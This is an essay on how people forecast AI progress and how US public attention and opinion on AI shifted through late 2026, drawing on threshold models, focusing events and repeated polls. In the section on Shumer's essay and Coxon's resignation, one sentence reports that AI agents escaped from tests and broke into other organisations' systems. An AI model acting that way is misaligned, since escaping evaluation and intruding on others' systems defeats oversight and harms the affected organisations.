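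Small differences in wording can also matter. The median forecast for Olympiad gold was June 2026 in Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) and November 2025 in Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* A company's unreleased model would not count for either question.

Definitions don't account for all of the disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Discussion may not reduce that disagreement much. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters discussed existential risks for four months,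 with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

People who agree on benchmark forecasts can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Lifland and the start-up Mechanize, whose timelines differ largely because they disagree about how informative benchmarks are. Others agree about capability but disagree about how fast it will spread.

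Conditional questions help separate these views. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted what would follow if AI systems reached hypothetical levels of performance. People who agree on what would happen if AI automated AI research may disagree only about when it will do so, but better benchmark data won't resolve a disagreement about what would happen.

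### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are now good at ordinary forecasting questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that others came second and fifth. The questions covered a wide variety of events, such as whether a US state or EU country would restrict building data centres. Part of the AI systems' advantage is that they can do laborious research for a single question. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes one that worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

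In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had reached parity with superforecasters on its ForecastBench test, with statistically indistinguishable scores. The claim may be premature. As *The copier line* recounts, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that all the human scores came from July 2024. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but its objection is fair because the AI systems had two more years to improve. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that most of the questions resolved so far are short-term.

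Scientific advances seem to be harder to forecast. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 advances across eight disciplines, all made public between January 2024 and March 2026. The researchers asked six models about advances that came after the models' training data ended.

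Given four possible methods, GPT-5.4 identified the successful one 79% of the time. But when asked whether an advance would happen at all, no model answered more than 53% of the questions correctly, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. All six models predicted dates that were too late on average, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and nearly three years for GPT-4o. For example, GPT-5.4 predicted that one finding about opioids would appear in November 2029, but it appeared in December 2025.

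Some of that lateness comes from the design of the test. Every advance in CUSP had happened by March 2026. Suppose ten advances each seem likely to take until 2028, and one comes early. Only the early one can be in the test, so even a forecaster with sensible expectations will look too slow. The yes-or-no results are harder to attribute to the test's design, although many of those questions depended on fine details of a finding. Better models than the six tested are also now available.

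None of this directly shows how well AI forecasts jumps in AI. It's sensible to use an AI system to collect base rates and find past cases, but to be more careful with the dates it gives and with its answers to questions of the form "If this happens, will that follow?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year ago, AI did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones, and that newer results are still to come.

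### Writing a question about a jump

"Will AI make a dramatic leap by the end of 2027?" is a bad question because neither "AI" nor "dramatic leap" has a fixed meaning, so two people could watch the same year and give opposite answers. A question that names a benchmark sometimes also needs to specify how the model is tested. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. Steinhardt's question about MATH excluded calculators, and soon after the June 2023 deadline a paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Without the calculator rule, forecasters on later MATH questions could have argued about whether that result counted.

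A better question would be:

> Will a model released to the public in 2027 score at least 15 points above the Epoch Capabilities Index trend for its release date? The trend starts on 31 December 2026 at the best score of any model public by then, and rises by 15 points a year. All scores come from the table on Epoch AI's website on 31 March 2028. If Epoch AI no longer publishes the index, the question is void.

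At the recent pace, 15 points is one year of progress. If the best score at the end of 2026 were 170, a model released on 1 July 2027 would need 192.5. Taking every score from the same table keeps the scores comparable when Epoch AI revises old results. The three months after the deadline leave time to test models released in December.

The deadline is also near enough to help show whose longer forecasts deserve weight. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking forecasters' accuracy on milestones six to 24 months away for this purpose. The question also separates a jump from a break fairly well. If the trend's slope doubled on 1 January 2027, the best score would not be 15 points above the old line until the last day of the year.

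## Why public attention moves in steps

Public attention to AI can stay flat for years and then shift within a week, even when the technology has hardly changed, so someone who forecasts AI's abilities perfectly can still be badly wrong about when the public will notice them. Social scientists studied such shifts long before chatbots existed, and their models show how a small cause can have a very large effect.

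### Thresholds

In a threshold model, each person acts once enough others have acted. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defines a person's threshold as the share of the group they would have to see join before joining themselves. His main example is riots, but the same idea applies to joining strikes, adopting new technologies and walking out of boring lectures.

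In Granovetter's example, 100 people stand in a square, with thresholds running from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody follows. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

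If F(x) is the share of people with thresholds of x or less, and r(t) is the share who have joined by step t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already joined.

Small differences also matter with more realistic thresholds. Granovetter modeled 100 people with normally distributed thresholds averaging 25 and varied only the spread. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the number who join gradually rises to six. Just beyond that point, it jumps to nearly 100. The average threshold is still 25, but there are now just enough people with very low thresholds to set off the rest.

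Chance can have the same effect. Suppose a large city has equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 form at random. In 37% of crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nothing happens. In another 14%, one person acts but nobody has a threshold of 1, so no one else joins. Two identical cities could therefore have very different histories, and a reporter would probably attribute the difference to politics rather than chance.

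Granovetter's model leaves no room for impulse, since people always act when their threshold is reached and never before. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed this assumption. They gave each person a probability of acting:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group already acting, and a lower m means more randomness. At m = 0.2, one of the values they used, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one person acting has a 45% chance of joining at each step. It then hardly matters that nobody has a threshold of 1, because someone soon joins anyway. A little randomness in individuals therefore made the group more predictable, and the effect was stronger in larger groups. Randomness can also start a cascade in a group that has no natural instigator.

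This is mildly encouraging for anyone forecasting how a whole country will behave. It suggests that the strength of people's interest matters more than the original example implies, and that one missing person matters less. But both papers use simulated people, and a forecaster almost never knows real people's thresholds.

### Opinions people keep to themselves

Thresholds are especially hard to observe when people hide what they think. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses this to explain why revolutions surprise even those with the best information. In September 1977 the CIA judged Iran to be an island of stability, but the Shah fell 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told his associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive.

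In Kuran's model, people choose what to say in public by weighing how others will reward or punish them and how uncomfortable it is to misrepresent their own view. The rewards and punishments depend on how much support each side seems to have. While the opposition looks weak, many people publicly praise a government they dislike. If a minor event makes the opposition look slightly stronger, the people who dislike the government most speak up, which makes it safer for people with milder objections to do the same.

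After a government falls, people reveal grievances they had kept quiet about, and almost any writer can use them to explain the fall convincingly. If the public suddenly turned against AI, commentators would find plenty of earlier signs, but that wouldn't mean they could have predicted the change.

Kuran has since told Persuasion, an online magazine, that hidden preferences also help explain the surprise at Brexit and Donald Trump's election in 2016. The case is weaker there, because close polls before the Brexit referendum had already shown that Leave might well win.

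The model fits some opinions about AI better than others. An employee may not want to say that her company's expensive AI project is useless, or that AI writes most of her reports. But plenty of people readily tell pollsters that AI worries them; they just seldom think about it.

Even without fear, people may stay quiet because they don't know what others know. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose 60 of a firm's 100 employees think its new AI tool is making their work worse, but each of the 60 will complain only if sure that at least 50 others will. A consultant surveys the employees and privately emails each of them the result. They all learn that 60 people agree, but none of them knows whether the others have seen the figure, so nobody can be sure that 50 others will complain. If the consultant instead reads the figure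 aloud at a staff meeting, it becomes common knowledge, because everyone sees everyone else hear it.

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Michael Chwe uses common knowledge to explain why Apple introduced the Macintosh in an advertisement during the 1984 Super Bowl. The Macintosh didn't work with other machines, so it was a better purchase if many people bought one, and each viewer knew that millions of others were watching. Published polls, televised hearings and popular products can create similar common knowledge about AI.

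### A tipping point in the laboratory

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues tested how large a minority has to be to change a group's behaviour. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants were in pairs. Both partners saw the same picture of a face, and each suggested a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Although nobody could see what the whole group was doing, each group settled on one name.

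The researchers then brought in confederates who always suggested a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than about 25% of the members, the old name survived. In the five where they made up about 25% or more, most of the other participants switched. One person is 4% of a group of 25, so a single extra confederate could change the outcome.

This is good evidence that a convention can tip, but it doesn't justify expecting public opinion on AI to tip when 25% of people hold some view. The participants had no reason to care which name won and were paid to agree. The confederates never gave in, and no equally stubborn group defended the old name. In the researchers' model, the tipping point also depended on how many past rounds people remembered. Opinions about AI are different because two people can disagree about AI without either having to change what they do.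 The result is more relevant to conventions, such as whether job applicants admit to using AI in a cover letter.

### Why attention fades

Tipping models explain how attention rises but not why it usually falls again. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argues that most major domestic problems in the United States suddenly leap into prominence, stay there briefly and then fade, though they are still largely unsolved. He divided this issue-attention cycle into five stages:

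1. Before the public notices, the problem may already be serious and experts may be alarmed.
2. The public discovers the problem, often through dramatic events, and is confident that society can solve it.
3. People realise that solving it would cost a lot of money and require sacrifices from large groups.
4. Interest declines. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to Downs, explains that some people are discouraged, some feel threatened by the prospect of change and others are bored, while a newer issue is usually on its way up.
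5. The problem enters a long limbo, with occasional bursts of interest.

Downs based the cycle on his impression of the environmental issue. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that he didn't measure attention. Peters and Hogwood tested the idea on 2,071 events between 1933 and 1982 in which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. Activity averaged 66% higher after the peak than before it in the five areas where they could make the comparison.

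So an issue can fade and still get more lasting attention than it had before. Downs also expected this, because by then the government has usually created an agency, and its staff and the people it serves have reasons to keep attention on the subject. But Peters and Hogwood measured government activity by the decade, so their results are of little use for estimating how quickly the public loses interest after a particular news story.

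Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a problem hurts a minority, comes from arrangements that benefit many others, and isn't exciting in itself. AI partly fits, because any job losses may be concentrated in a few occupations while many other people benefit from using it. But new models keep coming out, and each can renew public interest, so attention to AI may go through many short cycles instead of one long one.

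### Focusing events

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied events that draw attention to an issue, comparing the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls an event "potentially focusing" if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time.

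The word "potentially" is important because many disasters change very little. Birkland found that an event matters more when organised groups are ready to use it. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act within about a year and a half. Legislators had been arguing over similar bills for more than a decade before the spill broke the deadlock, and environmental groups already had their demands prepared.

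By this definition, a gradual decline in junior hiring is a poor focusing event, even if it does more harm than a dramatic accident. It has no specific date, and those affected may not realise they have anything in common. A single company's announcement that it was replacing 10,000 people with AI would fit the definition much better, although the company might have cut some of those jobs anyway. Forecasters who rank events only by harm are therefore likely to misjudge which ones will get attention.

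### When a product reaches people

Product releases are another, less dramatic source of sudden attention to AI. Most people don't read research papers or test results, so they learn about progress when it reaches a product they use. A company's release schedule therefore makes progress appear in steps, as Maria's visits every two years do, except that millions of people notice each step at the same time.

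ChatGPT is the best example. It came out on 30 November 2022, but selected developers had been able to use GPT-3 since June 2020, and OpenAI had removed the waiting list in November 2021. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (Will Douglas Heaven, *MIT Technology Review*, 2023), Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year before ChatGPT. OpenAI had since improved the model by training it to hold a conversation and to do what people meant. But for most people, the bigger change was that they could now use it for free on a web page.

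OpenAI's staff knew more about ChatGPT than anyone else, but that evidently didn't help them forecast its reception. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Heaven that he had expected ChatGPT to gain a following but not to become so popular with the general public. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel report in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023) that some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

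The use of ChatGPT also became common knowledge. People posted screenshots of their conversations, so anyone who tried it could see that many others were trying it too. Earlier users of GPT-3 had mostly worked alone or built the model into other products, where the public often didn't know it was there.

### A disappointing model that was on trend

GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, got almost the opposite reaction. Many people called it a disappointment, but it was roughly on trend. Its ECI score was about two points below what a gain of 15 points a year since o1 would have produced, and its time horizon was slightly longer than it would have been with a four-month doubling time.

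People compared GPT-5 with what they had been led to expect and with the models released just before it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said that using GPT-5 was like talking to an expert with a PhD, and the name suggested a leap as large as the one to GPT-4. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4, but anyone who had kept up with the models in between had already seen most of that gain. On launch day, a fault in the software that chose between models also made GPT-5 seem worse than it was. Some users missed the personality of GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had removed without warning, so the company soon brought it back for paying customers.

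AI models learn to handle people's everyday requests well early on, so people can miss even large improvements that come later. If someone uses AI to draft polite emails and the old model already did that well, a model that is much better at mathematics will seem no better, or worse if its tone is colder.

At the same time, GPT-5 brought much more capable models to people who had never chosen to use them. Three days after the launch, Altman posted figures for the share of users who used a reasoning model each day:

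| | Before GPT-5 | Three days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | under 1% | 7% |
| Users paying for ChatGPT Plus | 7% | 24% |

These figures measure daily use, though people often cite them as the share of users who had ever tried a reasoning model. If every free user had used one exactly once every four months, daily use would still have been under 1%. That pattern is very unlikely, but it shows that we can't infer from the figure how many had tried one. The figures come from the head of the company three days into a launch, and no outsider has checked them.

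They are still good evidence of a large gap between the models available and the models people used. Paying customers could use reasoning models from September 2024, and free users had limited access from January 2025. Having to pick a reasoning model from a menu apparently kept most people from using one on most days. When the software began selecting the model automatically, daily use among free users rose at least sevenfold, though 93% of them still didn't use a reasoning model on a given day.

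A forecaster predicting how the public will react to a new model should look at what people were using before, what they had been promised, and whether their own tasks will go noticeably better, none of which a benchmark score measures.

### What a forecaster can and cannot predict

In threshold models, moderate outcomes are often less likely than small or large ones, because a cascade that gets past the early gaps in people's thresholds tends to keep going. Suppose 3% of people name AI as the country's most important problem. A forecaster who thinks a cascade is possible might give an 85% chance that the figure will stay below 6% for the next year, a 5% chance that it will peak between 6% and 15%, and a 10% chance that it will pass 15%. These numbers are invented, but unlike a forecast of steady growth to 5%, they give a large jump a higher probability than a moderate rise.

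Some conditions that make a sudden shift more likely are visible beforehand. One is a wide gap between the best models and the ones most people use, especially if a company is about to make the better ones free and easy to access. Another is a difference between what people think and what they believe others think, which a survey can measure by asking about both. An event is also more likely to have lasting effects if organised groups have already drafted proposals.

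These conditions make a revolution more likely, but the initial probability is low. Kuran chose revolutions that happened, and many unpopular governments have lasted for decades. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2020), which tested his model in computer simulations, treats revolutionary cascades as possible but rare.

The models can't be used to predict when attention will jump. Suppose conditions are ripe and each week brings a 2% chance of an event that sets off a cascade. The average wait is 50 weeks, but there is about a 10% chance that the event will happen in the first five weeks and a 12% chance that it will take more than two years. Forecasters also can't tell which event it will be, because almost any of several could set off a cascade when conditions are ripe. So it can be reasonable to forecast that public attention to AI will probably jump at some point in the next three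 years, but not that the next OpenAI model will cause it.

### Would much stronger AI change people's minds?

Some people who worry about AI argue that the public's reaction to much stronger systems is hard to predict from present attitudes. Most people now picture AI as a chatbot that answers when asked. An AI that pursued its own goals for months might alarm them in a way that a cleverer chatbot would not. They often point to COVID-19, which went from a distant news story to dominating daily life within weeks in early 2020.

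Others expect people to interpret events to fit the views they already hold. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who believed there was solid evidence of global warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009, although the scientific evidence had not weakened. The reaction to COVID-19 supports both views, since alarm spread quickly at first, but Americans soon divided along party lines over how dangerous the virus was.

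The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident is a useful test because people in many countries learned of it at the same time. *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures before and after the Fukushima accident* (Wouter Poortinga, Midori Aoyagi and Nick Pidgeon, 2013) compared surveys from both periods. Support for nuclear power collapsed in Japan but stayed fairly stable in Britain. Germany, which was as far away as Britain, decided within months to close all its reactors. It already had a strong anti-nuclear movement and an earlier plan to phase them out.

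This suggests that people change their minds most when an event affects them directly, and otherwise tend to interpret it through the views and organisations already around them. Present attitudes are therefore a fair guide to how people would react to an ambiguous incident at an AI company they have never dealt with, but a much poorer guide to how they would react if AI took over most of the work in their own office.

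Neither side should be able to explain away every result. If an alarming event leaves opinion unchanged, someone who expects a great awakening can always say that the AI wasn't strong enough yet. If opinion changes, someone who expects people to keep their views can say that the new opinion was there all along. Both could prevent this by naming in advance an event that would count, the survey question whose answers should change, and how much they should change among people the event didn't personally affect.

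## How public opinion on AI changed between 2021 and late 2026

In 2021 more Americans were worried about AI than excited by it, and by 2026 the gap had widened. The timing is harder to determine because most polls that make the news use new questions and so measure concern on only one date. The useful evidence comes from a few American pollsters who have repeatedly asked the public the same question.

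Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more harm or good in people's day-to-day lives, and Birnbaum reports Quinnipiac's March 2026 results in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* covers a similar question from Bentley University and Gallup. Gallup also asks workers whether they worry that technology will soon make their jobs obsolete. Saad (2026) reports the latest answers in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*.

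| Latest survey | Answer | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 3,488 adults | "More concerned than excited" | 37% (November 2021) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Pew, 3,488 adults | AI will mean fewer US jobs over the next 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac, 1,397 adults | AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac, 1,397 adults | AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
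| Bentley–Gallup, 3,270 adults | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | nearly 40% (May 2026) |
| Gallup, workers only | I worry that technology could make my job obsolete | 20% (2025) | 27% (August 2026) |

### An early jump, then a later rise

Most of the 15-point rise in Pew's surveys, from 37% to 52%, happened in 2023. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI was still 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, and had reached 52% by August 2023. It has hardly moved since, while the best score on the ECI rose by 41 points from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Most of the rise in concern therefore came before the recent models, though a reader in 2026 could easily mistake it for a reaction to them.

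Concern has kept rising among adults under 30, whereas among people aged 30 and over it rose mainly in the first two years. In June 2026, concern among those under 30 reached 55%, a majority for the first time.

Part of the early jump may come from a change in the survey's wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that in 2021 Pew gave a short definition and then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", whereas it now asks about "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew treats the answers as one trend. To measure the effect of the new wording, Pew would have to give both versions to similar groups of people at the same time.

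Opinions about harm changed later. Quinnipiac's figure rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. If the April 2025 poll had the same 3.3-point margin of error as the March 2026 poll, the margin on the difference is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points, so the rise is well outside sampling error. The Bentley–Gallup figure also rose, but only back to about its 2023 level, when 40% thought AI did more harm than good.

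Pew's figure may have stayed flat while these two rose partly because Pew offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% of people chose in June. Someone who drifts from mildly hopeful to mildly worried can give that answer both times, but their answer to Quinnipiac's question would probably change. The Bentley–Gallup question also has a middle answer, though, so this can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people's feelings about AI settled early, and their expectations of how it would affect them got worse afterwards.

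### My job and everyone else's

When Gallup first asked workers in 2017 whether they worried about technology making their jobs obsolete, 13% did. dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* reports that the latest figure is 27%. Worry about layoffs, shorter hours or lower wages did not increase from a year earlier, so the rise doesn't look like general nervousness about the economy. College graduates used to feel safer than other workers, but the share of graduates who worry about obsolescence rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023 and 25% in 2026. Among all workers aged 18 to 44, 34% now worry, compared with 19% of older workers.

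The seven-point rise in one year may partly reflect sampling error. In past years this survey has reached only about 500 workers, and results from samples of that size could differ by about five points by chance alone. But a much larger Gallup survey also found a rise. In February 2026, 18% of the 23,717 workers surveyed thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025, according to LatestLY's *AI Adoption in American Workplaces Increases Amid Growing Concerns Over Job Displacement* (2026).

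71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only about a quarter of workers worry about their own. The two questions cover different time spans. Some of the unworried workers are surely right that other jobs are more exposed than theirs, but they can't all be right if job losses turn out to be widespread. Workers' worry about their own jobs is the better guide to whether people will retrain or save more.

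### Shumer's essay and Coxon's resignation

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, posted an essay on X called *Something Big Is Happening*, which drew about 80 million views within days. He compared the moment to February 2020, when few people had taken COVID-19 seriously. He wrote that AI could now do the technical part of his job, and urged readers to start using the best paid models.

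On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the same site that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked on pre-training for three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out his argument. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate, though he didn't claim it was fake. He also thought that researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. His post drew more than 100 million views.

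X counts a view when a post appears on somebody's screen, so neither number is a count of readers. Even if the numbers are taken at face value, Coxon's audience was only about a quarter larger than Shumer's, far too little to explain why the industry responded so differently. The day after Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) recounts that within days Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had called for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed. Shumer's essay had started many arguments, but it hadn't led the heads of the companies to call for a slowdown.

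Between the two posts, OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, only days before Coxon resigned. Over the summer, AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Employees of AI companies had written a letter about their worries. Joe Benton, a former teammate of Coxon's from the International Mathematical Olympiad, had left Anthropic's safety team in late August and later wrote on X that humanity might not survive the race, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. AI researchers had been issuing dire warnings for years, and it's quite possible that the same post would have drawn little attention in February.

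Shumer also told individuals to adapt, which a reader could do alone, while Coxon accused two named companies of acting irresponsibly, which gave reporters someone to ask for a reply. Shumer sells AI products, so his essay was easy to dismiss as promotion, whereas Coxon was giving up his career in the field. Hubinger's agreement then made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. Each insider who spoke probably made it easier for the next, as in a threshold model. Groups that had campaigned on AI risk for years were ready to spread the message, which Birkland found to matter after disasters.

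Any of these could be the main reason, and two cases aren't enough to tell which. The executives may also have already been close to calling for a slowdown and used Coxon's post as a convenient occasion.

### Did concern jump in September?

Pollsters asked Americans about AI in at least six national surveys that month. If Coxon's warning had changed many minds, the answers to the repeated questions should have shifted.

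Public opinion on AI barely changed between March and September 2026. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that this was up from 36% in August and the highest since the series began in March. But if the August sample was about as large, sampling error alone could easily produce a three-point difference.

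These polls could have missed a rise in concern of a few points. Quinnipiac's two-point fall has a margin of error of nearly five points either way, so concern could have risen by up to about three points. The Reuters/Ipsos result is compatible with anything from a one-point fall to a seven-point rise. A jump like the 14 points in Pew's figures after ChatGPT would be very hard to reconcile with either result.

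In both May and September, most adults surveyed by CBS News and YouGov expected AI to take jobs. *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports the May survey of 2,064 adults, and *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September.

The main evidence on the other side is a YouGov poll for The Economist, conducted on 18–21 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a rapid rise in concern, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. In September, people's view of how serious the risks are may have changed more than their view of whether AI is good or bad on balance. YouGov draws its samples from people who sign up to take surveys, which can bias the level of concern it finds but matters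 less for a change between two of its own polls.

The response may have been so small partly because many people were already worried. Coxon's warning could deepen their concern, but someone who was worried in March and more worried in September would give the same answer both times to a question with only two or three possible answers.

### How many people fear extinction?

Several of the September polls that asked about human extinction look very inconsistent with each other. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* adds an October result from ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos.

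| Poll | Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico/Public First, September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
| Politico/Public First, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

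The pollsters asked different questions, so all four figures could be accurate. A person who thinks extinction is unlikely but worth worrying about would be counted in the first row and possibly the second, but not in the other two. For the same reason, the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and the 33% from mid-October is not evidence that the panic subsided within weeks.

A poll result with no earlier one to compare it with has the same weakness. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Without an August poll that asked the same question, we can't tell whether these views had anything to do with Coxon.

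People were more consistent about what should happen next, with most wanting AI development to slow down and fewer wanting it to stop. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS found very little support for ending AI altogether, largely because people expected medical advances and thought the United States had to keep up with China.

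Democrats are now more worried than Republicans on most questions, but the size of the gap depends on what the pollster asks. It was seven points on Pew's question in June and 22 points on AP-NORC's in September. Because the questions were worded differently, these two figures can't show whether the parties are moving apart. It would be unsurprising if they were, since President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax" and opposes a slowdown.

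### Attention, and the midterm elections

Attention to AI probably jumped more than concern did. By 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. There had been no such news before, so there is no earlier poll to compare this with. The comparison between attention and concern is therefore a guess, based on how many people noticed a story about industry policy and how many editors paid for polls about it.

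Most voters in the midterm elections on 3 November named an issue other than AI as the most important facing the country. About four in ten named the economy and about three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues, including AI. Living costs also ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey before the vote (EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026)). These results fit the later stages of the issue-attention cycle, but they would look the same if most people had never thought of AI as a leading national problem.

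AI still affected the elections, mainly through data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI models. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Voters overwhelmingly backed local ballot measures to halt construction. Well-funded groups campaigning for faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*).

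The exit poll probably overstates how much people cared. A voter who hadn't thought about data centres all day can still call them a major factor when an interviewer asks about them by name. Judging by the AP poll, very few voters named AI as the top issue, yet more than half said data centres played a large role in their decision. The vote was also a wider defeat for the president's party, and Nazzaro and Frazin treat data centres as one of several causes.

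Opposition to data centres was strong long before Coxon resigned. In March, 65% of adults in a Quinnipiac poll opposed one in their community, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. In the NBC exit poll, 76% of voters did. Because the polls sampled different groups, the 11-point difference isn't a reliable measure of change. Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had once promised to make his state the centre of AI development, announced a halt to new permits earlier in the year but still lost the election. People turned against data centres because of their local effects, and didn't need an opinion on superintelligence to do so. A forecaster who watched only the debate about extinction would have missed the part of the backlash that got politicians voted out.

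### Has any change lasted?

Several surveys came out in October, November and December, but most of them are not evidence of how September's events affected public opinion.

On 20 October, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that AI had for the first time entered the top ten in Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, with harm to the political process third and harm to the economy seventh. But Chapman had interviewed its 1,221 adults on 7–21 April, five months before Coxon resigned. And according to the Greek site Gazzetta, in *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, this was the first edition with questions specifically about AI fears, so they could not have ranked in earlier editions.

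In the survey, 46% of people who use AI at least weekly fear its effect on politics, compared with 55% of those who never use it. Familiarity may reduce fear, or fearful people may avoid AI. If familiarity is the reason, wider use would gradually counteract the rise in concern. That effect is uncertain, though, because young adults in Pew's surveys tend to use AI more than older adults, and their concern is still growing.

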